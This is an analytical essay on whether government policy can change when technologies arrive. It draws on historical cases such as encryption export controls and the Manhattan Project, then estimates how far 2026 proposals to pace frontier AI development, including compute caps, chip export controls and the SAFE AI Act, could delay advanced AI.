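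Napoleon's blockade of British trade helps distinguish between these explanations. From 1803 to 1815, war and the blockade made British goods much harder to bring into northern France but changed little in the south. Comparing regions before and after, Juhász found that those that gained more protection from British competition built far more mechanised spinning capacity. Wool and leather, which traded less with Britain and had no new machines, showed no such effect. Britain's machinery ban stayed in force throughout, yet French spinners got machines in large numbers once they had a market, so the ban can't have been the main obstacle.

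The ban probably delayed the first machines abroad by a few years, and their widespread use by an unknown but modest amount. The blockade seems to have mattered more. In 1850, France and Belgium still had larger spinning industries than the Continental countries the blockade had not protected, and Juhász concludes that adoption was "far from inevitable".

### American controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War the United States treated encryption products as munitions, and exporters needed a separate licence for each sale. Barnett and colleagues say the restrictions of the 1990s collapsed within five years, but Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, date the policy from the early Cold War and judge that it prevented widespread use of encryption for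 forty of its fifty years. Whitfield Diffie helped to invent modern encryption and opposed the controls, so he had no reason to overstate their effect.

The policy did not delay the invention. Researchers published the main ideas in the 1970s, and when the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, sought legal power over such research, an expert committee offered it only voluntary review. Export law was more effective because a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Producing a separate, stronger version for Americans was expensive, so many companies left strong encryption out of the products they sold at home too.

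In 1992 the American government agreed to approve encryption products for export quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key. A personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month. A 56-bit key, the government's own standard since 1977, would have taken it 2¹⁶ times as long, or roughly 5,500 years. The government allowed freer export of 56-bit products in 1998 and dropped most limits on key length in January 2000.

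The export controls delayed strong encryption by about eight years if software companies would otherwise have sold it worldwide from 1992, or by about four or five if few customers wanted it before online shopping began to grow quickly in the middle of the decade. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found that the controls had a "nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". But the committee behind the report couldn't separate this effect from weak demand, because few people used encryption in the United States either. Although no law restricted encryption within the United States, the home market is a poor comparison because the export rules had weakened the products sold there too.

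Critics of the controls pointed to a survey that found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The committee answered that very few foreign companies built encryption into the general-purpose software people already used, and that most people don't bother with a separate program. It added that a government can control encryption hardware much like other munitions, while anyone can copy software perfectly at almost no cost. This difference is relevant to today's export controls on AI chips.

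Senior intelligence officials told the committee that they expected to lose much of their ability to intercept messages in the long run. They wanted the controls to delay that loss. In a text that Gillogly (1996) posted to a mailing list, writers who were apparently members of the committee called widespread encryption inevitable and said that the policy "can at most delay encryption's spread". So officials and critics agreed on something close to the eventual-arrival claim, but disagreed about whether the delay justified the controls.

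### Nuclear power and human cloning

The United States never banned nuclear power, but restricting its use also delayed the invention of better reactors. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, safety regulation made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity had cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants and small experiments, so engineers learned more slowly how to build reactors cheaply and safely.

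Such a setback can take a very long time to reverse. If each doubling of capacity cuts costs by 20%, undoing a tenfold cost increase takes more than ten doublings, or over a thousand times as much capacity.

France is a rough comparison. By the mid-1980s it got more than half of its electricity from reactors, while the United States still gets only about a fifth. By that standard the American delay is already more than 40 years. Policy explains only part of the delay, because France had little coal or gas of its own and American power companies had plenty of both. Regulation probably isn't responsible for the whole tenfold increase in cost either, since high interest rates in the 1970s also made large plants more expensive.

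Human cloning is harder to judge, because nobody knows when it became possible. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. Britain outlawed the cloning of babies in 2001 and many other countries have similar laws, though the United States has no federal ban. The lag has reached 30 years if human cloning became possible with Dolly, but only eight if it became possible in 2018, when Chinese researchers announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method.

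Laws may account for little of the delay in human cloning. In 2018, a scientist in China announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited with CRISPR, a tool other researchers had introduced only six years earlier. He went to prison, but his case shows that a ban doesn't deter everyone when the tool is easy to use. Nobody has shown that they cloned a person, so weak demand and cloning's high failure rate have probably mattered at least as much as the law.

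### Valuable technologies that people resisted

Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, thinks people hold back valuable technologies quite often. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists about ten areas in which concern about safety or ethics seems to have drastically slowed research or use, including fracking, genetically modified food and recreational drugs. She offers most of these as guesses, without estimates of the delay.

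Her vaccine example is one of the few with dates. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban delayed a vaccine by up to 30 years, because nobody can establish that a vaccine works without trials. But about twenty years after the ban ended, there is still no licensed strep A vaccine, so the ban was clearly not the only obstacle, and the delay it caused could be much shorter than the ban itself.

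The most precise estimate is for covid vaccines. In a *challenge trial*, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, so they don't have to wait for people to catch the disease. AI Impacts estimates that such trials might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month. Ethical rules discouraged them, and the first covid challenge trial came only after several vaccines had been approved. The same article mentions many thousands of lives lost to the delay, while AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives a range of 100,000 to a million.

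Scientists can delay a technology without any law. Researchers proposed in 1974 to cool the planet by scattering particles in the upper atmosphere, but for decades most climate scientists treated the subject as taboo. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. The taboo may have delayed serious research by up to 32 years. A mistaken belief about the law can also delay a technology. Matthijs Maas reports in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

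Grace also argues that the economic pressure to develop valuable technologies is weaker than people think. Her example is penicillin. Nobody seriously tried to turn Fleming's 1928 discovery into a drug until 1939, although no government prevented it and bacterial disease was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If 11 years passed before anyone seriously tried to develop such a valuable drug, a modest obstacle might well have added several more.

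### Crash programmes and subsidies

Governments have also tried to bring technologies forward. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, after spending about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union followed in August 1949, helped by stolen American designs and the knowledge that a bomb would work. Germany never got a reactor running. Without the American project, it is therefore hard to see how anyone would have had a bomb before 1949. The project probably brought the bomb forward by at least four years, and perhaps by ten.

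The atomic bomb came only six years after the discovery of fission, largely because a government at war paid for several expensive methods at once. This makes it weaker evidence for the short-lag claim than it first appears. Grace describes how Leo Szilard and other physicists tried to slow Germany's progress by arranging for journals to hold back nuclear research that might have helped German scientists. It is unknown how much this delayed Germany.

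President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in 1961, and Apollo 11 landed in 1969. Drago says the programme produced technologies that might not otherwise have existed for decades. This is believable for the landing itself. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, which suggests that ordinary commercial and scientific motives would not have sent anyone there in the 1970s or 1980s. The main doubt is whether the Soviet Union would have got there anyway, since it had its own programme, though it might have dropped it without an American rival.

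Drago also credits Apollo with providing a stable early market for integrated circuits, which combine many electronic components on one chip. Engineers invented these circuits in 1958 and 1959, before Kennedy's announcement, so Apollo can't have brought the invention forward. It could only have made the chips cheaper sooner. The same is true of the large solar subsidies, which came decades after Bell Labs demonstrated a practical solar cell in 1954.

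Drago doesn't estimate how many years either policy saved, but a simple calculation gives an idea of the size. Suppose the price depends only on how many units the industry has ever made, and subsidised buyers account for a share *s* of them. If total output doubles every *T* years, then without those buyers the industry would have reached the same price later by

delay = *T* × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))

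If subsidised buyers took three-quarters of all solar panels and output doubled every two years, the delay would be four years. It would be nearly seven years if their share were 90%, and about 13 if it were 99%. For integrated circuits, with a government share of 90% and output doubling every year, the delay would be a little over three years.

These estimates are illustrations. The real delays could be longer, because expensive panels would also have attracted fewer unsubsidised buyers, or shorter, if research would have cut the price anyway. The formula also suggests that early purchases save less time in an industry that is already growing quickly.

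### Do bans work only when there is a substitute?

Barnett and colleagues expect attempts to prevent a technology to fail unless it has substitutes or its advantage is slow to arrive. American nuclear power, their example of a technology with substitutes, fits this well. So does the machinery ban, which failed against a technology with no good substitute. Encryption also fits if we judge its advantage year by year. Nothing else could protect a message travelling between two computers, but few businesses needed that protection until the 1990s. When trade moved to the internet, the advantage became large and immediate, and the controls fell within a decade.

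Nuclear weapons, the model case for Barnett and colleagues, fit their argument less neatly. Maas counts between 31 and 38 national programmes that governments started or considered, and most of those governments gave up. Barnett and colleagues could answer that many of these countries had an ally with nuclear weapons, which was a kind of substitute. That is a fair answer, but it uses "substitute" very loosely. If an alliance counts as a substitute for a bomb, a treaty might count as a substitute for other dangerous technologies.

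Cooling the planet is the most difficult case for their explanation. AI Impacts puts the possible benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century and the cost at $1–10 billion a year, yet nobody has done it. Some of the benefit would come late, since the worst damage from warming lies ahead. A more important reason may be that no company or country could keep most of the benefit. AI Impacts regards this as the biggest weakness in its own cases, because a benefit shared by everybody may not give any one company or country enough reason to act. Pfizer, for example, would not have earned much more by selling its covid vaccine a month earlier. AI developers, by contrast, expect to collect a large part of the technology's value.

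Drago's charge that Barnett and colleagues' position is unfalsifiable applies here too. They can say that a technology's advantage wasn't decisive if it stays unbuilt, and that it was decisive if someone builds it despite a ban. Their treatment of cloning is open to this criticism, because they call its advantage too slow only after a generation in which nobody has done it.

The best reply is to define the advantage before looking at the result. Someone could specify how large the benefit must be, how soon it must come, how much better it must be than the next best option, and who must receive it. People who don't know what happened could then score past technologies using only what experts believed at the time. If governments had blocked many of the high-scoring technologies for long periods, the explanation would be wrong. Nobody seems to have done this. The 1996 statement on encryption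 comes closest, because it called widespread use inevitable four years before the controls fell.

Using forecasts from the time would also avoid a bias that Maas describes. When a government abandons a promising project because of risk or political infighting, people later tend to assume it could never have worked. The project then drops out of the count, and bans look less effective than they were. Lists like Grace's have the opposite bias, because their compilers were looking for cases of restraint.

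### How far the dates moved

The table gives rough estimates for these cases. For some of them the figure is only an upper limit.

| Policy | What it mainly affected | Change in date |
|---|---|---|
| British machinery ban | Use abroad | First machines probably a few years later |
| US encryption controls in the 1990s | Use | Four to eight years later |
| US nuclear regulation | Use and better designs | More than 40 years later by French standards, only partly because of policy |
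| Laws against human cloning | Invention | At most 8 to 30 years later so far |
| US ban on strep A vaccine trials | Invention | At most about 30 years later |
| Rules against covid challenge trials | Use | More than a month later |
| Manhattan Project | Invention | Four to ten years earlier |
| Apollo | First Moon landing | Probably decades earlier |
| Solar subsidies | Use | 4 to 13 years earlier, on illustrative assumptions |

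The claim that a technology arrives at about the same time whatever governments do is false as a general rule. Apollo is enough to refute it if a Moon landing counts as an invention, and the Manhattan Project changed the arrival date of a weapon that several governments wanted. Policies have also changed when technologies came into use, by similar amounts, and this matters because a technology usually affects society through its use.

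The evidence that bans delay inventions is weaker. None of these cases clearly shows a ban adding ten years to the wait for an invention that many people wanted and could profit from. The strep A ban may have done so, but there is still no vaccine, so the ban's effect can't be isolated. Governments have rarely tried to stop such an invention before anyone had made it, so we can't infer much from the lack of clear successes about what a determined attempt would achieve.

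The claim that technologies eventually arrive fits these cases better. Spinning machines and strong encryption spread despite laws against them, and the Manhattan Project and the solar subsidies probably hastened technologies that would have come anyway. The possible exceptions are mostly technologies that few people now want. In the 1950s the physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody has built it. Human cloning and cooling the planet are more serious exceptions, but a few decades of restraint can't show that either will never happen.

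## How much could policy move the date of advanced AI?

AI developers need chips, electricity, money, researchers and data. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, point out that a policy can slow AI in only two ways. It can give developers less of something they need, or make them use what they have less efficiently, for instance by requiring a safer but slower method. The length of the delay depends on which prerequisites a government can restrict, and on whether developers can make up for a shortage of one with more of another.

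### Who controls AI's prerequisites

Chips are the easiest to control. NVIDIA and Google design most of the world's AI chips, TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Ownership is concentrated too. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, so American law probably applies to most of the world's AI chips.

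Control over electricity is spread more widely, among utilities, grid operators and local officials. Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so that many H100s would need about a gigawatt for the chips alone, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Newer chips need less power for the same work. Nobody can hide a site of that size, but a company that one state turns away can try another, or install its own gas turbines.

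The money comes from a small number of companies and their investors, and the amounts are rising quickly. If a developer's computing power grows fourfold a year while each dollar buys 49% more of it every year, spending has to rise about 2.7-fold a year. After five years, computing power has grown about a thousandfold and spending nearly 140-fold, so a developer with $5 billion of chips today would need about $700 billion worth. Investors may well refuse before spending reaches that level, so money could become the limiting factor even if governments do nothing.

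Drago thinks talent is the scarcest prerequisite. He says that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was turned down, and reportedly had to add another half a billion. Governments can influence where such people work, through visas for example, but they can't easily reduce their number. The researchers can also act themselves. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Human talent will matter less as AI does more of the research, because a company can then add AI researchers by adding chips.

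Data gives governments the least control over when advanced AI first arrives. Anyone can collect text from the web, and doing so costs little compared with buying chips. Data matters more for companies trying to catch up, which often train on the answers of better models. The leading companies can make that harder by restricting access to their models.

### What slower hardware would do

Suppose a capability needs 1,000 times today's *effective compute*, which is the amount of hardware multiplied by the gain from better methods. If hardware grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold. Now suppose a policy cuts hardware growth to twofold a year.

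| Yearly gain from methods | Years with hardware growing 4× | Years with hardware growing 2× | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 3× whatever the hardware | 2.8 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| 3×, falling to 1.7× when hardware slows | 2.8 | 5.6 | 2.8 |

With improving methods, the same policy gains about one year, or nearly three if researchers need more compute to find better methods. Cutting hardware growth from fourfold to twofold a year halves the number of doublings, from two to one. The bottom row assumes that the policy also halves the doublings from methods, which lowers the yearly improvement from methods from threefold to about 1.7-fold, the square root of 3.

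A complete freeze on hardware would make the difference much larger. The capability would arrive in 6.3 years if methods still improved threefold a year, and never if they stopped improving too.

The truth is probably in between, since researchers found the transformer with a single machine but needed large training runs to get most of its benefit. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If so, research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute. After a year of the slower growth, researchers would have half the compute they otherwise would and work at about 70% of the speed, so methods would improve about 2.2-fold a year instead of threefold. The shortfall would grow each year.

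### Published estimates of the delay

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) contains the most explicit model of this question. It forecasts METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that an AI model completes half the time. The forecast assumes that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that methods improve at a rate set by the compute researchers use for experiments, adjusted for ideas getting harder to find. In the long run, the growth rate of methods is then proportional to the growth rate of that experimental compute.

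From 2019 to 2025, horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Combined with the assumptions, this gives a simple rule:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

The growth rates here are logarithmic, so half as many doublings in compute means half as many doublings in the horizon, as in the bottom row of the table.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's own projection of its spending on compute up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. This slowdown delays a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033 if the model must succeed 50% of the time, and by seven years if it must succeed 80% of the time. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. The projected slowdown is commercial, but under the rule the delay would be the same if a government caused it.

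To check the assumptions, they compared models of different sizes from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share nearly the same methods, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. On a logarithmic scale, the horizon rose with compute in a fairly straight line, with the same slope in both families, though the line seemed to flatten among the largest models. They call the evidence limited, but if the flattening is real, the delays get longer, and a one-week horizon would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

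Their model leaves out human researchers, which Drago would consider a serious mistake, but including them changes the result little. Using an estimate for OpenAI that gives researchers twice the weight of compute in finding better methods, they calculate that halving the growth in compute would slow the horizon's growth by about 45%, compared with 50% in the simple version. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff has grown only about 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute, so staff growth explains less of the past progress.

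A bigger weakness is that the model rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI improves its own methods so fast that chip supply no longer limits progress. That was a reasonable simplification in November 2025, but it looks riskier now that AI does a growing share of the research. The steady trends have also broken. Time horizons now grow about twice as fast as before, and OpenAI's pretraining loss fell sharply in 2026 without a matching jump in chip supply. At the newer rate, models might pass the one-month milestone before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The proportional rule could still hold over longer periods if the 2026 burst used up an overhang that OpenAI had already paid for.

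The speed of algorithmic progress is just as uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. If it were 37-fold, cutting hardware growth from fourfold to twofold a year would delay the thousandfold capability by less than three months, unless algorithmic progress slowed too.

Larsen and Dean propose limiting each company, starting in January 2027, to spending at most 15% of its compute on making models more capable, with the rest going to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress driven by AI, by about a year.

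A simple calculation gives the same figure. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company starts out with 64% of its compute on this work, so a 15% cap cuts the amount to less than a quarter of what it was. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, the capped amount returns to its old level in about a year. A limit on the share therefore delays progress by a roughly fixed amount of time, however long the limit lasts, whereas a limit on growth adds to the delay every year. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely not enough to prevent disaster, and they want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

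### American chips and Chinese models

American controls on AI chip exports to China are the nearest thing to an experiment on a prerequisite of AI. In October 2022 the United States stopped NVIDIA from selling its best chips, the A100 and H100, to Chinese buyers. NVIDIA then offered them versions with slower connections between chips, and a year later the government banned those too. If compute matters, Chinese models should have fallen behind.

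Chinese developers are behind, but only by a few months, according to Parrack's estimate from October 2026. That fits the four-month lag of the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, although the two figures measure different things. We can't infer from either what the gap would have been without the controls.

A short gap doesn't show that the controls have failed or that compute hardly matters, because in a field that moves this fast, even a large shortage of chips produces a small gap in time. Suppose Chinese laboratories know all the same methods and lack only compute. With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, a laboratory with 3.5 times less hardware is about six months behind. Even the whole ninefold difference between the countries would account for only about ten and a half months.

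Several other things blur the result:

- Chinese companies bought chips before each new rule took effect. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model behind its R1 reasoning model on 2,048 H800s, one of the versions that NVIDIA had designed to comply with the first rules.
- Some chips got through anyway. At hearings in December 2026, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang about NVIDIA chips that allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.
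- Chinese developers can train on the answers of American models or copy published methods. Parrack adds that they could close much of the gap overnight by stealing a model outright.

American companies also spend more on chips, so the controls can't be responsible for the whole ninefold difference. In the longer term, the controls may speed up the development of China's chip industry by giving it customers who can't buy elsewhere.

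This experiment is also limited because the controls slow China, which is behind, and so affect when China gets advanced AI much more than when anyone first builds it. Testing whether policy can change that first date would require a restriction on the leader, and no government has yet imposed one for long enough to measure its effect.

### Proposals to slow AI, as of December 2026

Several governments and companies are now considering such a restriction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models' capabilities, so that work on the risks can keep up. He had previously called the transition to powerful AI inevitable, which is consistent with wanting it to come later.

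"Pacing" has become the usual word for this, as opposed to a complete pause. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, says the idea is appealing because society could go faster when it feels secure and slower when it doesn't. He also complains that nobody has agreed what pacing would mean in practice. Lifland and colleagues offer some specific versions. One would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Another would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

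The most relevant proposal in Congress is the SAFE AI Act. Three members of the House of Representatives, one of them a Republican, released an outline in November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would let CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI, require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on what goes into developing those capabilities. They think CAISI could use these powers to forbid fully automated AI research.

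A power to limit growth would move the date only if CAISI used it, and the draft sets no rate. Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, though the emergency power would take effect almost immediately. In the case where methods depend on compute, effective compute would grow about 42-fold in those 18 months and would then need to grow another 24-fold to reach the capability. Halving the growth rate from then on would delay the capability by 1.3 years, less than half the delay from an immediate start.

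None of the three bills is law, and the two rivals would affect development less directly. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. A company that can't release a model may still be able to use it internally to build the next one, so requiring approval is more certain to delay public use than development, although lost revenue would eventually slow development too. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

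California may act sooner. On 8 December, state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would take effect on 1 April 2027. It would limit the share of compute that the largest developers may use for frontier AI research, and would make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. The bill doesn't yet specify the share or the length of the wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, think it might gain "quite optimistically, a year or so". They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, so they have no obvious reason to play down its effect.

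Their main worry is that algorithmic progress keeps widening a loophole in the bill, which exempts models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of what GPT-4 took. With better methods, a new model below that line can already outperform older, larger ones, so a company might do its research with small models and escape the rules. Any limit based only on hardware will weaken like this unless somebody keeps lowering it. They also fear that the bill would come too late, because they forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

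#### Policies that speed AI up

Governments also have policies that favour faster AI development. In 2022 Congress set aside $39 billion for subsidies to American chip factories, and in July 2025 the Trump administration ordered faster permits for large data centres. China has put large public funds into its own chipmakers.

These policies probably move the date by less than their size suggests. If they raised the growth in hardware from fourfold to fivefold a year, the thousandfold capability would arrive about three months sooner if methods improved at a fixed rate, or five months sooner if methods sped up as well. Private money is already making hardware grow so fast that extra growth saves little time. Some of the subsidies also pay companies to build in Arizona what they would otherwise have built in Taiwan. The effect would be larger if private investors cut back and public money kept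 the factories going.

### One country's pause and an agreed one

When only one country slows down, the first advanced AI may come from another country. Suppose American companies would build it at the start of 2030 and Chinese companies six months later. If the United States pauses for three years and China carries on as before, advanced AI arrives in mid-2030, so the pause delays it by six months. If both countries pause for three years, it arrives at the start of 2033.

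An American pause would cause a longer delay if the follower depends on the leader. Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. If losing that help slowed them by a year, the American pause would delay the first arrival of advanced AI by 18 months. Nobody has measured how much help Chinese companies get. Their short lag behind the leaders could mean that they get a lot, or that they are good at AI themselves.

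Parrack thinks the United States could slow down without falling behind China because its real lead is in chips. American laboratories could match China's pace of research with a fraction of their compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. Working more slowly might not even delay progress. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, some of which more careful work might have avoided. This is a good answer to the fear of falling behind, but slowing down in this way would not delay the first advanced AI past the date when China would build it on its own.

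How much that matters depends on how long a delay one wants. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) believes that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so will probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. Amodei disagrees, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) that the size of the risks depends on choices by developers and governments. Lifland quotes him as calling a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. A week later, according to Betz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, Amodei said he would accept a pause if it included China and was verifiable.

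Verification is the hard part of any agreement, and it is easier for some prerequisites than others. Inspectors can count chips and see power lines, but a country can hide a better method and get more from the chips it has declared. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job their chips run, sort the jobs by purpose and let an independent auditor check the totals. They admit that the sorting will be difficult, since much research makes models both safer and more capable. But rivals who could check each other's totals would have less reason to suspect each other of cheating.

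### Does "inevitable" mean we should help?

Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting readers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago sees a contradiction, since people who really believed an outcome was certain would have no need to work for it. He compares Barnett and colleagues with Marx, who called the workers' revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. Drago thinks the company tells engineers that its goal is inevitable because it needs their help to reach it.

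The charge of contradiction applies only to the claim that the date is fixed. Someone who is sure that a town will eventually get a hospital can sensibly help it open sooner. Barnett and colleagues' best reply is that the same is true of AI. They can consistently argue that full automation will come anyway and that each year of delay is a year without its benefits. They do say that wanting to delay automation is understandable but misguided, because the benefits will probably far exceed the downsides.

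If joining in is right because automation is good, inevitability adds nothing to the case. A reader who thought automation would be harmful could accept that it is inevitable and still conclude that each extra year without it was worth fighting for. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett himself was less optimistic than the essay, guessing that there was a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. The company's answer is that people could live on investments, charity and government redistribution. Perhaps they could, but governments would have to arrange much of that, and they would do it better with more time.

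Many engineers accept a simpler version of this argument, that if they don't build advanced AI, someone else will. For one replaceable person this is often nearly true. But an engineer who makes no difference to the date doesn't bring cures any sooner either. If an engineer's work does bring the date forward by a week, the engineer shares responsibility for the good or harm that results. Drago adds that incentives don't excuse anyone from moral responsibility for their choices.

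The inference is weakest for the people AI companies most want to hire. A company that offers one researcher $1.5 billion presumably doesn't think the next candidate would do as well. The inference is also weak for large groups. Any one of the thousand employees who signed the letter about pacing could leave without much effect on the date, but their employers could not easily replace them all at once.
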